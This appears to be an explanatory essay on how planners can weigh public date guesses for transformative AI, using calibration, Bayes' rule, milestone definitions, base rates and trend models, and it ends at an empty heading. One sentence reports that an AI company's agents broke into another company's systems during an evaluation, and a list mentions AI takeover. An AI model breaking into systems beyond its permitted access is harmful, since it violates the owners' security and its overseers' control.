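# How much weight to give a guessed arrival date for transformative AI when planning

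## What a date guess is, and three ways it could count as evidence

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. The term overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Nobody knows when either will arrive, but researchers, company heads and forecasters regularly make public *date guesses*, in which they name a year or a short period. Governments, funders and people choosing a career then have to decide what to do about these guesses. This is difficult because even when nobody can refute a date, there may be no good grounds for giving it a particular probability.

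Suppose that in December 2026 a planner gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 35% chance of arriving in 2030–2036, and a 45% chance of arriving later or never. A researcher with a good reputation then announces that it will arrive "by the end of 2029". The planner had already considered that possibility but thought it only 20% likely, whereas the researcher states it without qualification.

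Real planners face a wider spread than that. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put AGI at 2050, assuming it comes this century. That report defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Training specialists or building a new institution takes years, so a planner who waits for the forecasters to agree may start too late.

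### From one date to a spread of dates

The planner's three percentages are a coarse version of an *arrival distribution*, which is a person's set of probabilities for every possible arrival date, including never, adding up to 100%. A finer version of the same beliefs might look like this.

| Arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 7% | 11% |
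| 2029 | 9% | 20% |
| 2030 | 8% | 28% |
| 2031 | 6% | 34% |
| 2032 | 5% | 39% |
| 2033 | 5% | 44% |
| 2034 | 4% | 48% |
| 2035 | 4% | 52% |
| 2036 | 3% | 55% |
| 2037–2050 | 20% | 75% |
| 2051–2080 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2080, or never | 10% | 100% |

The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2029 with 9%. The rows near the bottom have larger percentages, but 20% spread over the fourteen years from 2037 to 2050 is less than 1.5% a year. The *median* is the date by which the planner thinks arrival is 50% likely, here during 2035, when the running total passes 50%. The *80% interval* runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance, here 2028 to 2080. The planner can't calculate an average date, because "never" has no date to include.

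The mode and median are six years apart because the distribution is right-skewed, meaning it has a long tail of later dates. Arrival can't happen in the past, so the yearly probability climbs to its peak within three years and then declines over decades. Only a fifth of the total probability lies before the end of 2029, and it takes six more years, each less likely than 2029, to reach half. The mode is also quite insensitive to changes in the tail. If the planner became more doubtful and moved ten percentage points from 2030–2036 to "never", the mode would still be 2029, while the median would move to about 2040.

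So someone with these beliefs could truthfully say both that 2029 is the most likely year and that the odds are four to one against arrival by the end of 2029. Something similar happened in *AI 2027* (2025), where Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues set their scenario in the year that was then their mode, though their medians were somewhat later.

### Plausible and calibrated

A date is *plausible* if nothing known rules it out. Calling it plausible means saying that it deserves some probability, without specifying how much.

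A date doesn't become highly probable just because nobody can refute it. Suppose a critic can't refute "by the end of 2029" because no law of nature or measured trend rules it out. The critic presumably couldn't refute 2034 or 2052 either, and the same may be true of every year in the table. But the probabilities for all the years have to add up to 100%, so most years can get only a few percent each.

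A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration describes many forecasts taken together, so nobody can check it from a single one.

People usually look for such a record in weather forecasting, because new forecasts can be checked every day. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from programmes in the United States that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found more mixed results for a single provider. They collected about 169,000 forecasts that The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, issued for 42 places over 14 months, grouped them by the stated chance of rain and how many days ahead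 they were made, and counted how often it rained in each group.

The channel's same-day forecasts were close enough to the actual frequency of rain to take at face value when they gave a chance between 40% and 90%, but not when they gave a low chance. When the channel gave a 20% chance, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Rain would have followed about 986 of these 4,930 forecasts if they had been calibrated, but it followed only about 270. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, because by the test that Bickel and Kim used, a true 20% chance would have produced a frequency between about 18.5% and 21.5% in 99 cases out of 100.

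Forecasts about AI should be calibrated even though they look years ahead. Bickel and Kim make this point about weather forecasts, and the same logic applies to AI. A 20% forecast should come true 20% of the time whether it concerns the next hour or the next year. Forecasters become less able to tell one case from another as they look further ahead, but they can still be calibrated by staying close to the *base rate*, the frequency with which the thing happens in general. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) gives this as the standard example of forecasts that are calibrated but not sharp, where "sharp" means close to 0% or 100%. In its data, rain fell in about 22% of the twelve-hour daytime periods. A forecaster who announced 22% every day would have been well calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella,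 which is one reason forecasters use scoring rules that reward both calibration and sharpness.

The researcher in the invented case has made one forecast, without a percentage, about something that has not happened yet, so a count like Bickel and Kim's is impossible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts (ones whose outcome is known) among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting in general. A record on shorter-term questions might substitute for the missing one, but how well is uncertain.

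### Bayes' rule

None of this makes an uncalibrated or untested guess worthless. How much it is worth depends on *Bayes' rule*, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

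Suppose the chance of rain today is 20%, and a neighbour leaves the house with an umbrella. If she takes it on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Seeing the umbrella therefore multiplies the odds of rain by 4, from 1:4 to 4:4, which is a probability of 50%. But if she takes the umbrella every day, the ratio is 1, and seeing it should not change the estimate, even on days when it does rain.

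The likelihood ratio depends on how often a person says or does something in each of the two cases, and the number in a statement can be a poor guide to that. For example, it rained after 18% of all the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts. According to Bickel and Kim's counts, the channel had forecast a 20% chance of rain in about 9% of the cases where it rained and about 33% of the cases where it stayed dry, a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.26. A viewer who started at 18% and heard "20%" should therefore have lowered their estimate to 5.5%, even though the forecast taken at face value was a slight reason to raise it.

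Before the announcement, the planner's odds that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2029 are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more likely this researcher would be to make the announcement if transformative AI were going to arrive by then than if it were not. A researcher who has been saying "within three years" for a decade would probably have made it either way, so it is little evidence of arrival, just as the neighbour who always carries an umbrella is little evidence of rain.

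### Three claims in one phrase

People who urge planners to treat a credible guess as evidence may mean that it should change planners' estimate of the probability of that date, that it should add a scenario to the list of things to prepare for, or that it should become the date they plan around. These claims need different support, so each has to be tested separately.

The announcement should change the planner's probability only if its likelihood ratio differs from 1 and the planner has not already counted the same evidence. If the 20% came partly from this researcher's papers, or from the data behind them, it already includes most of what the announcement could add.

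Another question is what the evidence bears on. Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward mainly because METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he objects that they concern the automation of AI research. People with late dates usually disagree about a separate step, whether automated research then leads quickly to AI that matches or exceeds top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In terms of Bayes' rule, Tadepalli's position is that METR's report can have a ratio well above 1 for the first step and a ratio of 1 for the link from the first to the second. A planner who cares about the second step would then have to be careful not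 to treat evidence for the first as evidence that the second will quickly follow from it.

Putting a scenario on the list takes much less evidence. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners work with. Those planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they work out a response anyway. They look for scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and demand preparation, so they have to judge plausibility but don't need a likelihood ratio. In the invented case, though, the researcher deserves little credit, because anyone who gives 20% to arrival by the end of 2029 should have had early arrival on the list already. The announcement might serve as a reminder, or it might include details about what would arrive and in what order, which a contingency plan needs and a percentage alone doesn't provide.

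Plausibility is a weak entry requirement because so many scenarios meet it. A planner could list arrival in 2028, arrival in 2045, a collapse in AI investment, and many others that nobody can rule out. To decide which ones to fund, the planner eventually has to consider how probable each one is and how much it would cost to prepare for it.

Planning around the date means hiring, budgeting and scheduling as though transformative AI were certain to arrive by the end of 2029. That makes sense only if most of the probability lies near that date or the plan loses little if the date is wrong. The planner puts 80% on arrival after 2029 or never. Even if the announcement doubled the planner's probability of arrival by the end of 2029 to 40%, it would still be less likely than not.

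Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies much the same distinction to 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%, though not far below, and thinks it is clearly a mistake not to take the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously. He also worries that some people have begun to treat this possibility as their baseline scenario. He considers a plan bad if it presumes we have longer than that, or if it presumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. A plan can avoid both faults, but not if its schedule is built on a single year. A schedule built on 2029 would need a fallback for the 2030s, or would have to commit few enough resources that the planner could accept losing them.

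## Establishing what the guess claims

The planner can't yet compare the researcher's guess with their own 20%, because the two may not concern the same thing. The researcher named a date for transformative AI without explaining what would count as transformative AI, how likely it was, or what the date took for granted. Most public date guesses have gaps like these, and five questions usually bring them out:

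1. Which event does the speaker mean?
2. Which date, and what has to have happened by then?
3. How probable does the speaker think it is?
4. What conditions does the speaker assume?
5. Is the date a forecast, a target or an illustration?

### Which event

Experts' dates can depend heavily on how a question describes the event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

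An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the 69-year gap. They suggested that, to the extent that the two questions describe the same event, the wording caused the gap. So someone who says AI researchers expect human-level AI around 2047 could just as accurately have quoted 2116 from the same survey. The answers are also three years old, and they were already changing quickly. The same team's survey a year earlier had put the "every task" date at 2060.

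The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much more detailed definition. In its survey of April and May 2026, a system had to meet the 90th-percentile standard on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and be commercially available at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. It isn't entirely clear what standard they had in mind, because a footnote to the published results describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which requires more skill than the 90th percentile.

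The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones instead. The earliest is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to the world's best human research team. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is what the group usually means by AGI. None of the group's definitions mentions price, sale or general agreement.

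| Event | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner keep its AI than the best human research team | Probably 2027 (November 2026) |
| TED-AI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
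| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Most panellists agree that a system on sale meets the standards of skill and cost | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 (medians, spring 2026) |
| Machines better at every task | Unaided machines are better and cheaper at each task | 2047 (50% date, October 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Unaided machines are better and cheaper in each occupation | 2116 (50% date, October 2023) |

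The Automated Coder has a later date than the harder milestone below it only because that forecast is seven months older. (Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.)

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), rightly warns against comparing dates such as 2027 and 2050 directly, since they measure different things. Even so, most of the gap must be a real disagreement about the technology, though some of it may be due to evidence that appeared after the panel answered. A TED-AI would meet LEAP's standard of skill more or less as soon as it existed. It might then take some years, but hardly twenty, for a company to put it on sale, for the price to fall and for the panel to be convinced.

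Some guesses come with no definition. Nathan Benaich, an investor, publishes the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists nine forecasts, the last of which is, in full, "AGI 2027." Under the report's grading rules (State of AI Report, 2026), every prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". This one has a deadline, but people use the name "AGI" for several different events. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) comments on three of the nine predictions but not on this one. The only reason Lee found for it on the report's website was that AI is progressing very fast.

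A prediction from the year before shows what a threshold adds. Benaich had forecast that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and that advertising spending on AI agents would reach $5 billion. By October 2026 people were buying things through agents, but there was no evidence that either figure had been reached, so the report counted the prediction as a miss. Lee considers it the most useful of that year's predictions because it taught readers that agent shopping had started and was still small. "AGI 2027" has no such threshold, so readers won't be able to learn anything similar from it, whatever happens.

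Lee also offers two defences of the prediction. The first is that it may be more of a proclamation for the report's tenth year than a measurement. The second is that leaving AGI undefined could be more honest, because people disagree about what it is and the choice of definition largely determines the date. But readers then have to supply their own definitions, so a minister and an investor who both act on "AGI 2027" may be preparing for different things.

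Anyone who wants to assess an undefined guess first has to define what would make it true. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analyst wrote an explicit test for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 and judged that the prediction had about a 6% chance of passing it. The analyst also thought that AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years. The 6% applies only to the analyst's test, and Anthropic might have written a different one.

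However, a definition can be too precise. Suppose the researcher restated the guess as "AI that can replace 99% of the people in fully remote jobs". This would be easier to check, but the date would now depend on the last few jobs, including some that the law or customers might reserve for humans. Those jobs hardly matter to a planner who wants to know when civilisation will start to change. The planner would also need a second forecast, of how long before or after that milestone the important changes will come. A vaguer definition that is close to what the planner cares about can be better, as long as both people know roughly what it means.

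### Which date

"In 2029", "by the end of 2029" and "around 2029" are different claims, and "within three years" depends on when someone said it. For AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland had to reconstruct what he and Kokotajlo had believed in earlier years. He generally took a bare year to mean the middle of that year, so he recorded "2030" as mid-2030 and the similar-sounding "end of year 2029" as the start of 2030, six months earlier.

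A bigger difference is whether the date refers to building a system or releasing it. A company could reach a milestone like the Superhuman AI Researcher before anyone outside knew. According to dates from the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had been using its Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks when it announced the model in April 2026. LEAP's definition requires the system to be on sale and the panel to be persuaded. The same view of the technology would therefore lead to a later date under LEAP's definition than under the AI Futures Project's.

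The deadline for judging a guess may not match its date either. Benaich's predictions are for the following twelve months, and he published the 2026 edition in October. If the next edition also appears in October, he will have to grade "AGI 2027" more than two months before 2027 ends. He had this problem in 2026 with a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of that year's elections. The report graded it a partial success because the November vote hadn't taken place yet.

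Which of these dates a planner needs depends on what they are preparing for. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may be timing when they talk about AI timelines:

- the development of a system with particular capabilities
- some effect in the physical world
- the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- AI's takeover of AI research
- a visible takeover by AI
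- the death of everyone

An official preparing for job losses needs to know when AI will affect the physical world. Someone trying to keep AI under human control has to finish before the point of no return, which might come while daily life still looks normal. If the researcher's "end of 2029" refers to visible effects, the person working on control could have less time than the guess suggests.

### What probability

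A year given without explanation can be the speaker's mode, their median, or the earliest date they take seriously. The reception of *AI 2027* is probably the best-known example of people confusing these.

*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, has a fictional company, OpenBrain, automate AI research during 2027. That was their modal year for AGI, but their medians were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained the choice of 2027 at the time in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. When they began work in summer 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves AI, was 2027. It later moved to 2028, but they left the story in 2027 because that was still his mode and because it would have been annoying to change.

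In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers covered it as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January Lifland listed mistakes in the coverage. Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with new medians, or with the new model's output. Others presented the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's settings, which gave later dates.

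The size of the apparent retreat depends a great deal on which two numbers one subtracts. These are the two men's dates for AGI, with a bare year counted as its midpoint:

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' mode with Kokotajlo's mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Authors' mode with Kokotajlo's median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
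| Authors' mode with Lifland's median | 2027 | January 2035 | About 7.5 years |

The newspapers were right that the dates had moved later, and two and a half years isn't trivial for someone whose median had been three years away. But a reader who made the last comparison would have thought the change three times as large. The AI Futures Project was partly to blame, as Lifland more or less conceded, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. (Its forecasts have since moved earlier again.)

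The episode also involved a less familiar statistic, the date a forecasting model gives when every input is set to its median. These inputs are uncertain quantities, such as how fast AI is currently speeding up programming. The model's median date is calculated differently, by running the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random and taking the median of the resulting dates. Lifland notes that the two dates sometimes differ significantly, so they aren't interchangeable.

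A forecaster's own date can differ from the one their model gives. In April 2025 the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes in the model and factors it left out. When a speaker cites a model, the planner should ask whether the speaker would give the same date without it.

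A full distribution removes most of these ambiguities. Kokotajlo published one for TED-AI in early 2026. Its mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, and 13% during the one after that, which ends in January 2037. Although he is known as a leading believer in early arrival, he gave the remaining 24% to later or never.

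Forecasters' own headlines need the same care. The November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues has the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they call the Superhuman AI Researcher only "likely" and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance. These are very high probabilities for so near a date, but someone who read only the subtitle could easily assume they were above 90%.

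### Under what conditions

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates would from then on assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with, for example, no government stepping in to slow it down. The AI Futures Project had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied that the authors were allowing for such slowdowns, but they had hardly thought about them, and some were explicitly assuming there would be none. Earlier dates from the same people may therefore rest on different assumptions from one author to the next.

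The authors think a forecast of this kind is more informative than one that tries to guess how likely various slowdowns are. That seems right for a government deciding whether to intervene, which wants to know what will happen if it doesn't. But most planners have no say in the matter, and have to prepare for whatever governments and companies end up doing. They need to convert the forecast:

chance of arrival by a date = (chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of arrival despite it)

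The November range for TED-AI before 2028 has a midpoint of 50%, which also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A forecaster might accept that figure but think there is a 30% chance of a substantial slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival before 2028 to 10%. Their overall probability should then be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Their median date therefore has to be later than the end of 2027, which would be the median for someone who assumed no slowdown. How much later depends on how long they expect a slowdown to last.

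The 30% is invented, but a substantial slowdown isn't a remote possibility. Benaich reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training work in 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, and that Anthropic paused or rolled back selected research. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, are themselves calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If a substantial slowdown happens and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that won't show whether the forecast was any good. Anyone who wants to hold them to it would need to agree with them beforehand on how large a slowdown counts as "substantial".

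LEAP's 2050 depends on a condition of another kind, which is that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance of this. If it happens, the experts give a 25% chance that it will be by 2039 and a 75% chance that it will be by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough unconditional figures:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
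| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts' overall 50% date is somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the median answers to two questions may not come from the same person. But "experts say 2050" clearly makes arrival sound more certain than the experts thought it was.

Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would presumably break that assumption. It is less clear whether a war would break the AI Futures Project's assumption, since it isn't a decision to slow AI down. The researcher in the invented case may never have considered the question, so it is worth asking.

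### Forecast, target or illustration

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this goal in October 2025 and a nearer one, an "automated research intern" by September 2026, but admitted that the company might totally fail. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported meeting the intern goal.

A target is a date that somebody has decided to work towards, whether or not they expect to meet it. A company might choose a date it has a 30% chance of meeting because an ambitious deadline attracts staff and investors. So a planner can't simply use March 2028 as OpenAI's median in an arrival distribution. The target is still some evidence, because OpenAI can direct a great deal of money and computing power at it, and the company reported meeting its intern goal on time after announcing it almost a year ahead. But OpenAI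 itself decided what a research intern was and whether it had one. The target is also for an automated researcher, which isn't AGI, so a commentator who writes "OpenAI expects AGI by March 2028" has changed the event as well as turned a target into a forecast.

An illustration has a date because its story has to happen at some time. *AI 2027* is partly an illustration and partly a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their "best guess" and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they also describe it as "one of many possible futures". Readers can take the year fairly seriously, because Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it the most likely one. But the story also includes dozens of further events, among them a move by the Chinese government in mid-2026 to consolidate the country's AI projects, which they now think hasn't happened. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable,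 so the full story is far less likely to come true than AGI is to arrive in 2027, and a failed detail doesn't refute the date.

Illustrations are also harder to keep current than forecasts. Kokotajlo could change his median from 2027 to 2028 in a moment, but moving the story to 2028 would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. The year in a scenario may therefore reflect what its authors thought when they started writing.

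### The researcher's guess as a complete claim

With the gaps filled in, the announcement might become:

> "I think there is a __% chance that, by 31 December 2029, at least one company will have an AI system that could double the rate of technological progress, whether or not the system is for sale. This assumes that no government or agreement between companies substantially slows AI development before then. This is my own forecast, not my employer's target."

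The researcher would have to supply the missing percentage, and preferably also a median and an 80% interval, so that the planner could see how the remaining probability is spread over the years after 2029. They would have to choose a measure of technological progress, or a proxy for it, because there is no agreed way to tell when the rate has doubled. They would have to confirm that they mean a system that *could* double the rate, since actually doubling it would also require time for factories and laboratories to put the technology to use. They would also have to define a substantial slowdown and say how likely arrival by 2029 would be if one occurred.

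The researcher and the planner may disagree much less than it seemed. The planner also has 2029 as the most likely year, so if the researcher was only naming a most likely year, the two could have identical distributions. Or the researcher might put the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 25%, assuming no slowdown. If the planner thinks there is a one in five chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by then, the researcher's answer converts to 0.8 × 25% = 20%, the same as the planner's original estimate.

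## Testing whether the date is plausible, and what passing the test shows

Once the researcher has explained what "by the end of 2029" means, the planner can ask whether the date is ridiculous. The three common checks are to look at how long people have tried to build transformative AI without success, to extend a measured trend to some threshold, and to list everything that would have to happen first and multiply the probabilities.

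### The base rate

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, and human-level AI has been one of its aims ever since. Seventy years of failure must be some evidence against success in the next three, but how much?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem. He asked how likely a sunrise tomorrow is if we know only that the sun has risen every day so far. The share of past days with a sunrise is 100%, but using that as the probability is far too confident after, say, three sunrises. Laplace's *rule of succession* amounts to adding two imaginary observations to the record, one success and one failure.

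With AI, n years of failure become n + 1 failures in n + 2 observations, so the chance of another failure next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of a failure in the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. If the planner multiplies these fractions together for m years, nearly everything cancels and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

chance of arrival in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

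At the end of 2026, n is 70 if the planner counts from 1956. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029, three years later, is then 3/74, or about 4%. If the planner counts from 2012, when neural networks of the modern kind first clearly won a major image-recognition contest, n is 14 and the chance is 3/18, or about 17%.

The start date determines the answer because the formula's only inputs are the number of years tried and the number of years ahead. Counting from the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, for example, would give 3/8, or 38%. No start date is neutral. Counting from 1956 includes decades when computers were far too weak for transformative AI, and people pick 2012 because they know that things went well afterwards.

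*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out a worse problem. When the count starts and n is 0, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. So anyone who counts from 2012 has to accept that an observer in 2012 should have given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving in 2013. Much of the 17% comes from that assumption.

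Davidson's solution is to choose the first year's probability deliberately. If it is 1/N and everything else stays as in Laplace's rule, the chance of arrival in the next m years becomes m/(N + n + m − 1). (Laplace's own rule has N = 2.) To choose N, Davidson looked at how long comparable projects had taken. One of his comparison groups was ambitious goals that serious scientific fields had set out to achieve, and the 11 examples he listed had a median completion time of 75 years. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, though he called all the arguments for it fairly weak. These are the resulting chances of arrival by the end of 2029:

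| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| 1/100 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 1/1000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With Davidson's values, the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected the project to take centuries learns little from either 14 or 70 years of failure.

A separate setting in the framework, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's guide to the framework, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the estimate starts at 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

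Most of the argument is now about the first year's probability, which may not be easier to settle than the start date. A reader who commented on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* thought that a "first trial" of building AGI isn't a clear enough event to have a sensible probability, and called the method useless. That seems too harsh, since the table shows which assumption a person needs to reach a high probability.

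But the estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system counts as one, recent years contain far more attempts than the 1960s did. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years and 15% when he counted increases in computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

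The framework also leaves out how capable AI already is. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. As of December 2026, the omission probably makes them too low.

A planner can't rule out any future date this way, because the formula never gives a probability of zero. The base rate is more useful for spotting overconfidence. Someone who puts an 80% chance on arrival by the end of 2029 must be relying on evidence about AI itself, and the planner can ask what that evidence is.

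### The trend

A trend is the obvious evidence of that kind. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a simple model based on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. An uplift of 1x means AI doesn't speed them up at all. The model assumes that the amount above 1x grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

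The model needs three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was then 2x, that the excess was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. So the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings would take it to 16, and reaching 19 takes about 4.25. At 5 months each that is 21 months, which leads from mid-August 2026 to May 2028. In general:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

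This is what happens when one input changes and the others stay at Kokotajlo's medians:

| Input changed | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Current uplift is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
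| Threshold is 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues discuss all of these numbers except the 10 months, which is just double Kokotajlo's figure. The 4x and the 3.5 months come from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.04x and 1.2x come from a METR study, and METR thinks they are too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The 32x is the median threshold in the AI Futures Project's more complicated model.

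An Automated Coder by the end of 2029 passes this test fairly comfortably. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the Automated Coder would arrive later than that only if the excess took more than about nine and a half months to double. A guess of "by the end of 2026", made that August, would have failed, because the excess would have had to double about once a month.

The threshold is the weakest input, since nobody has observed an Automated Coder. One reader asked the AI Futures Project why a speed-up of any size should mean that a company could do without its programmers. An AI that multiplies a programmer's output by 20 might still produce nothing useful alone, in which case the line could pass 20x while the company still needed its programmers.

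The researcher's guess is also about a later event. The uplift trend stops at the Automated Coder, which isn't yet a system that could double the rate of technological progress. The planner has to add an estimate of the time between the two without a comparable measurement. According to Tadepalli, people with late dates usually think this stretch depends on things such as collecting data in fields outside AI research, which faster coding may not help much.

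Even for the Automated Coder, the trend gives a date and not a probability. The three forecasters who published the model worked from much the same evidence, but Lifland put the chance of an Automated Coder by about the end of 2029 at 50%, Halstead at 60% and Kokotajlo at almost 90%. Lifland's estimate was lower partly because he allowed more for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

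Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because he chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously picked numbers that fitted their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

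### The required steps

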